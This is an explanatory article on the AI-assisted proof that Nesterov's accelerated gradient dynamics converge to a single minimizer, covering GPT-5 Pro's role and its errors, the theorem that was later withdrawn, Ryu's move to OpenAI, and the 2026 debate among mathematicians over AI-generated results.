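This is half of a weighted average of H over the past, with more weight on recent times. If H tends to H∞, then D tends to H∞/2. But D is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖² near z₁ and close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖² near z₂. A quantity with a single limit cannot keep returning to two different values, so z₁ = z₂.

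For example, suppose a trajectory on the real line had cluster points at 0 and 1. Then D = x² − (x − 1)², which is −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1. The trajectory would keep returning close to both points, so D would swing between values near −1 and +1 forever, which the linear equation rules out.

### From the equation to the algorithm

For NAG the argument is nearly the same, with sums in place of integrals. The momentum weights come from a sequence of numbers tₖ that grow roughly like k/2. If Dₖ is the difference of squared distances at step k, and Hₖ is the suitably scaled difference of energies, then

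Dₖ = (1 − 1/tₖ)Dₖ₋₁ + (1/tₖ)Hₖ

Each step moves D a fraction 1/tₖ of the way towards H. These fractions shrink like 2/k, slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The influence of the starting value therefore shrinks to zero, and Dₖ has the same limit as Hₖ. There cannot then be two distinct cluster points, for the same reason as before. Jang and Ryu also prove point convergence for Kim and Fessler's improvement on NAG. The theorems do not establish how fast the iterates converge, or to which minimizer.

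Ryu announced the continuous-time result on X on 21 October 2025 and the result for NAG on 24 October. The same day, Radu Ioan Boţ, Jalal Fadili and Dang-Khoa Nguyen sent him a manuscript that also proved point convergence for NAG. They had built on his first post but worked independently of the second. They describe their theorem as the algorithmic case of Ryu's, so their paper is not evidence that others were about to find the main idea anyway.

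Their theorem is more general because it also covers infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces and FISTA. In infinite dimensions, it establishes only weak convergence, in which the inner product of xₖ with each fixed vector converges but the distance from xₖ to the limit may not shrink to zero. FISTA is the version of NAG for the sum of a smooth function and one with kinks, and it applies a resolvent after each gradient step. Boţ and colleagues called Ryu's first discrete proof "unnecessarily convoluted" and credited its later simplification to a lemma they had pointed out to him.

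*Trajectory convergence and o(t⁻²) rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) later used a similar comparison of two cluster points for constrained problems, again including a damping parameter of 3.

### Three evenings with GPT-5 Pro

Ryu was looking for a problem that had been open long enough for others to have tried it but might still have a short proof. On three consecutive evenings, after his son had gone to bed, he worked with GPT-5 Pro from eight until midnight and went through nearly a dozen approaches.

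About 80% of GPT-5 Pro's arguments were wrong. Ryu added the correct intermediate steps to his prompt as he went and abandoned approaches once he judged them exhausted. When an idea looked new, even if it was only partly right, he asked the model to develop it. He found that the model was better at checking a proof in a new chat than in the one where it had written the proof. Before posting the result, he checked the argument several times himself and had a student verify it.

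In OpenAI Academy's account, Ryu compares the work to running through a maze and estimates that GPT-5 Pro made it three to ten times faster. He told OpenAI that the problem could have taken him weeks alone, but that this "was never going to happen" because he would have given up after three days. These are his own estimates, and there is no attempt without the model to compare them with. The remark about giving up seems more informative, since it suggests that the steady supply of new ideas helped partly by keeping him working on the problem.

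Starting with the differential equation was important too. Jang and Ryu report that GPT-5 and later versions fail when asked to prove the theorem for NAG directly. Given the continuous proof as a guide, ChatGPT produced the discrete one, but Jang and Ryu are confident they could have done that step themselves in a day or two.

### Who found the argument

The published accounts differ on how much the model did. Jang and Ryu say that they filtered out the errors, assembled the valid facts and chose which directions to pursue, while ChatGPT generated candidate arguments and "ultimately" produced the final one. OpenAI gives the model less credit, reporting that it proposed a way of restructuring the equations that "was not correct as written" and that Ryu developed more rigorously on his own. GPT-5 suggested several key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof. OpenAI Academy,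 however, credits the model with the decisive step, on the third night.

Some of the disagreement may be over wording, because "final argument" could mean either the key idea or a finished proof. Still, it is hard to see how the model could have produced the final argument if it was unable to put the proof together. Jang and Ryu's account probably deserves the most weight, since they did the work, but none of the accounts is disinterested, because Ryu joined OpenAI that winter. The accounts agree that the model contributed important ideas and that Ryu had to correct its mistakes.

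Jang and Ryu call the continuous proof "quite simple in hindsight" and say that people could certainly have found it without AI. They add that subtracting the two energies was not obvious, and that Ryu and several other researchers had missed it in earlier attempts.

Ryu did not list GPT-5 as an author because he decided he had used it as a tool. He wanted the paper to show traditional mathematicians what such a model could do for them, so he followed their conventions and wrote the text himself. The subtitle describes the proof as AI-assisted, and a section of the paper explains how he and Jang worked with the model.

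### A single prompt, and a gap in the answer

After the announcement, the computer scientist James R. Lee sent Ryu a single prompt that had been enough to get a proof of the continuous-time theorem from GPT-5 Pro. The prompt contains the problem, an instruction not to search the web, and a hint to consider pairs of possible cluster points. Jang and Ryu tried it in October 2025 and report getting a correct proof on the third attempt. They include that chat in an appendix. They call the hint "quite mild", but this may understate its help, since the crucial step in their own proof is a comparison between two cluster points.

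The printed proof is also not correct as it stands. GPT-5 Pro replaced the standard energy with

F_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ‖X − z + ½tẊ‖² + ¼t²‖Ẋ‖² − ∫ s(f(X(s)) − f*) ds

where the integral runs from a fixed starting time up to t. It showed correctly that F_z never increases. It then stated, without giving a reason, that F_z is bounded below, and concluded that F_z converges and that the integral of t‖Ẋ‖² is finite. But the integral in F_z has a minus sign, and nothing in the argument stops it from growing without limit.

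In fact it can. *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer* (Ryu, 2026) gives a convex function for which both integrals are infinite at damping 3. The other terms of F_z stay bounded there, so F_z falls to minus infinity. The function's gradient changes too abruptly at the minimizer to be L-smooth, but the example meets the only two requirements GPT-5 Pro had listed for its argument: convexity and a twice continuously differentiable solution.

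The theorem is not in doubt, because Jang and Ryu's own proof uses neither integral. The model's version is also easy to repair by dropping the extra terms, returning to E_z, and solving the linear equation as above. In the chat, then, GPT-5 Pro found the decisive comparison after a hint, but did not produce a complete proof from a single prompt. Other runs, including Lee's, may have been sound.

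Repeating the experiment is now difficult. By the time Jang and Ryu revised the paper, OpenAI had replaced the original GPT-5 Pro. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, found their paper online when allowed to search. It also solved the problem without searching, but its training data may have included the published proof.

Ryu's 2026 example also helps explain why the question had stayed open. For damping above 3, earlier proofs first showed that these two integrals are finite and deduced point convergence from that. Boţ and colleagues had already doubted that this approach would work at 3, and the example shows that it cannot work in general.

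The example is a function f on the plane. Near the minimizer, f depends only on the distance r from it and rises roughly like r/(−log r). Further out, an extra one-sided term pushes the ball off a straight path, so it arrives with some angular momentum J, a measure of how strongly it circles the minimizer. Friction of 3/t makes J exactly proportional to 1/t³, so t³J is a constant κ > 0 and the sideways speed is κ/(t³r). Because r is at most a constant times (log t)/t², this speed is at least a constant times 1/(t log t). The integral of that function is infinite, so the ball travels an infinite distance as it converges to the minimizer. Gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, reaches the same minimizer in finite time. Ryu attributes all the proofs in this later paper to an internal OpenAI model and describes his own role as digesting them and making the write-up clearer.

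### The withdrawn claim

The first version of the 2025 paper also included a theorem that, for damping r strictly between 1 and 3, the trajectory still converges to one minimizer whenever the set of minimizers is bounded. Jang and Ryu later withdrew the theorem because of an error that "fully invalidates the argument".

The mistake appears to be in the last step. The proof repeats the subtraction with an energy adapted to r, and arrives at

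D(t) = (H∞/(r − 1))t³⁻ʳ + a remainder that is small compared with t³⁻ʳ

Since D is bounded and t³⁻ʳ grows, H∞ must be zero. The proof's next step, that D tends to zero, does not follow. With r = 2, the remainder only has to be small compared with t, so it could oscillate between −1 and 1 forever. At r = 3 the power is t⁰ = 1, so the remainder does vanish, which may be why the extension looked convincing.

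Jang and Ryu say they did not check the model's argument carefully enough because it was not their main result and looked like a natural extension of the case they had proved. They present the episode as a warning that experienced researchers can overlook gaps in mathematics written by AI. The flawed chat in their appendix seems to be a second example. The January 2026 revision was a journal submission, and Ryu was still citing the paper as a preprint in April.

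In that revision they describe the range from 1 up to 3, including 1, as completely open. Below 1 the trajectory can fail to converge. The first version has a simple example, a valley whose floor is flat from −1 to 1. Only friction acts on the ball as it crosses the floor, so its speed falls like 1/tʳ. For r ≤ 1 the integral of 1/tʳ is infinite, so the ball always reaches the far side, climbs the slope and comes back, and never settles. This calculation seems to work at r = 1 as well, which would leave only the values strictly between 1 and 3 open.

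## The move to OpenAI and public views on AI in mathematics, October 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI's account of the Nesterov proof, published on 24 November 2025, described Ryu as a UCLA professor. By 2 February 2026 he had joined the company's synthetic data team. According to OpenAI Academy, his main task there is to improve the model's mathematical ability. He probably moved between those dates, although he may have accepted the job earlier.

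It is less clear whether he has left UCLA for good. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, released on 28 April 2026, he called his professorship "my previous job", but UCLA's online directory still listed him as an assistant professor in August. The listing may be out of date, or he may be on leave, as professors who go to industry sometimes are. There is no public record of his exact start date, any leave arrangement or his reason for moving.

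Synthetic training data is material that a computer generates for training a model. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can often check the answers. For instance, one could have a model invent thousands of convex quadratic functions and try to minimize each of them, then keep only the solutions where the gradient at the proposed minimizer is zero and train the next model on those. Proofs are harder to check because a wrong argument can look much like a right one, as Ryu knew from working with GPT-5 Pro. One remedy is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The methods Ryu's team uses are not public. The clearest published evidence of his work at OpenAI is his 2026 paper on the Nesterov ODE, where he credits an internal model with the proofs.

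### Views before the move

Ryu formed some of his opinions before he worked for OpenAI. In a thread on X in October 2025, he wrote of a "watershed moment" and made a comparison with chess, where computers overtook the best human players decades ago. Late that year he was more restrained, saying that AI could speed up research but could not yet define fundamentally new mathematics.

His experience with the Nesterov problem fits that judgement. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5 invented no new mathematical tools but was good at using existing ones and at finding ideas in neighbouring fields that Ryu might not have come across. He called it "a very unusual collaborator" because it would propose things "completely out of the blue". He thought mathematicians could work with the model by judging the ideas it supplied, since they usually have a sense of whether a rough idea will work. This requires a user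 who knows the subject well enough to recognize a mistake.

He also thought attitude mattered: "If you want the model to fail, it will fail." That is sensible advice for someone who wants a proof, but it would be a poor rule for measuring how good a model is, because a patient user discards the failures and remembers what worked.

### The April 2026 podcast

Ryu was already an OpenAI employee when he appeared on the company's podcast with his colleague Bubeck, so neither had much reason to play down the models.

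Ryu recalled that in early 2025 the models could not work out who owed what after a camping trip with 17 shared purchases. A year later, he thought that ChatGPT could do all the mathematics that a physicist or chemist needs, provided that they check its answers, for example by running simulations. He made an exception for professional mathematicians trying to discover new mathematics. Bubeck went further, saying that he already saw "glimmers" of new mathematics and predicting that within a year or two models could do more or less everything that human researchers do.

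Ryu thought one obstacle to deep results was the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, which he put at roughly 50 pages of a mathematics paper. Many papers are longer, and the thinking behind even a 10-page paper would fill far more than 50 pages. Mathematicians cope by summarizing their ideas in notes and returning to them over months. Ryu expected AI to do something similar, because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already does. During long sessions on huge collections of code, it occasionally condenses the conversation so that it can continue.

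He also expected mathematics to become more interconnected. Much research is so specialized that an author may know of only five living people who will care about a result, and twenty years later nobody reads it. But an AI model will have read it and can point it out to someone in another field who needs it. Bubeck had described an example earlier in the podcast. A website listed a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős as open, but OpenAI's model found the answer in a paper from an unrelated field, written in different terms. When Bubeck then announced ten solutions of this kind on X, many readers took them for new proofs. Ryu had already told OpenAI in November, before the public record of his job there, that he expected ideas from adjacent fields to become more accessible.

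Checking a long proof can take years, and journals sometimes publish proofs with fatal errors. Ryu said OpenAI had tested its models on published mathematics and found many minor mistakes and many major ones, but he gave no figures. He thought AI could check a paper within about a week of its release, whereas mathematicians might now wait five years to be sure it is correct. He admitted the models were not yet perfect at this, and the theorem he and Jang had to withdraw is another reason for caution.

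Both men worried about the loss of skills. Bubeck feared that people would ask ChatGPT to explain results in simpler terms and end up with a shallower understanding. Ryu saw the same problem in programming, where students no longer have to struggle with a debugger, a tool for tracing errors in code, which he called "very dangerous". The OpenAI Podcast transcript does not name the speakers, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* attributes the point about debuggers to Ryu. Ryu probably also said that whoever controls an AI agent should take responsibility for what it produces, though this remark directly follows one of Bubeck's. Mathematicians already put their reputations at risk when they publish under their own names, and the speaker wanted more of that.

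Ryu has made no known public statement on AI safety or alignment.

### How the forecasts fared

OpenAI's models soon went well beyond what Ryu had described. In May 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), with results on ten long-standing problems. The company began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, as Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Whether Ryu contributed to the new internal model is not public.

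*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the October release, which covers 372 problems. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, of which it fully solved around 6%.

Ryu's exception for research mathematicians was out of date within six months. His earlier judgement about fundamentally new mathematics is harder to test, because the October papers mostly answer questions people had already posed. An answer to an old question can still contain a new idea, and Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who has criticized how OpenAI presents its results, has acknowledged that some of the AI's ideas are novel.

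The expert's role also changed. Ryu had spent twelve hours correcting and steering GPT-5 Pro to get one theorem. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Finding a proof no longer always requires a specialist to guide the model, although choosing the problem and understanding the answer may still require one.

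His forecast about longer work was more accurate. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If a page of mathematics is about 1,000 tokens, Ryu's 50 pages are 50,000 tokens, and the model processed 20 to 400 times as many. But it took only hours, whereas Ryu compared the work to notes that a mathematician builds up over months.

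The evidence on checking is mixed. About 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers and modified 14 others one day after the release. That is very fast by the standards Ryu complained about, though more checking beforehand might have caught the errors. In November, *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, reported that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into a language like Lean, is changing mathematics. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, recommended using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the work.

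### The dispute over OpenAI's proofs

In the podcast, Ryu had predicted that mathematics would be "so much fun" because solutions would come faster. Many mathematicians were unhappy that autumn. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 included Pierre-Louis Lions, whose 1979 remark about three operators had led to Ryu's prize-winning paper.

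The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could help people understand mathematics, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because whoever found it had to develop new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught to students. If a model produces the answer and nobody does the rest of this work, the problem is no longer open, but mathematicians may never gain the understanding that solving it would once have brought. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work behind them.

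The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He also argued that a community can interpret AI proofs as it interprets human ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such proofs are beyond understanding, but it does less to address the medallists' concern about who will do the interpreting and whether they will want to.

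OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). One of its nine unpaid members, who had signed the declaration, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that OpenAI's response to it had prompted the group's formation. He added that members had signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements.

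The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and on 29 September published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A week later, in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company wrote that it had drawn on these recommendations for the October release. It followed some of them more closely than others:

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
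|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, calling such tests important for developing tools for scientists |
| Deposit results in a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, along with estimates of computing used |
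| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of results and promised more |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Support human understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding where the money goes | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The first dispute is probably the hardest to resolve. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, but until it does, outside mathematicians cannot use it or know which of their problems it will solve next. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the mass release had ruined the careers of young mathematicians and destroyed their research plans. He also suspects that drafts he had entered into ChatGPT contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI denies this.

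In The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026), Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, objected that a reader who gets stuck in one of OpenAI's proofs has "no one to ask". Her complaint is about the lack of people who know the proof and can discuss it. That lack would remain even if the reader tried talking to ChatGPT, which Ryu had said in April makes mathematics feel less solitary. AGMAI's members describe a long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Ryu largely followed that norm with the main Nesterov proof, though not with the theorem he later withdrew. If Kra is right, nobody has done this for many of the October papers.
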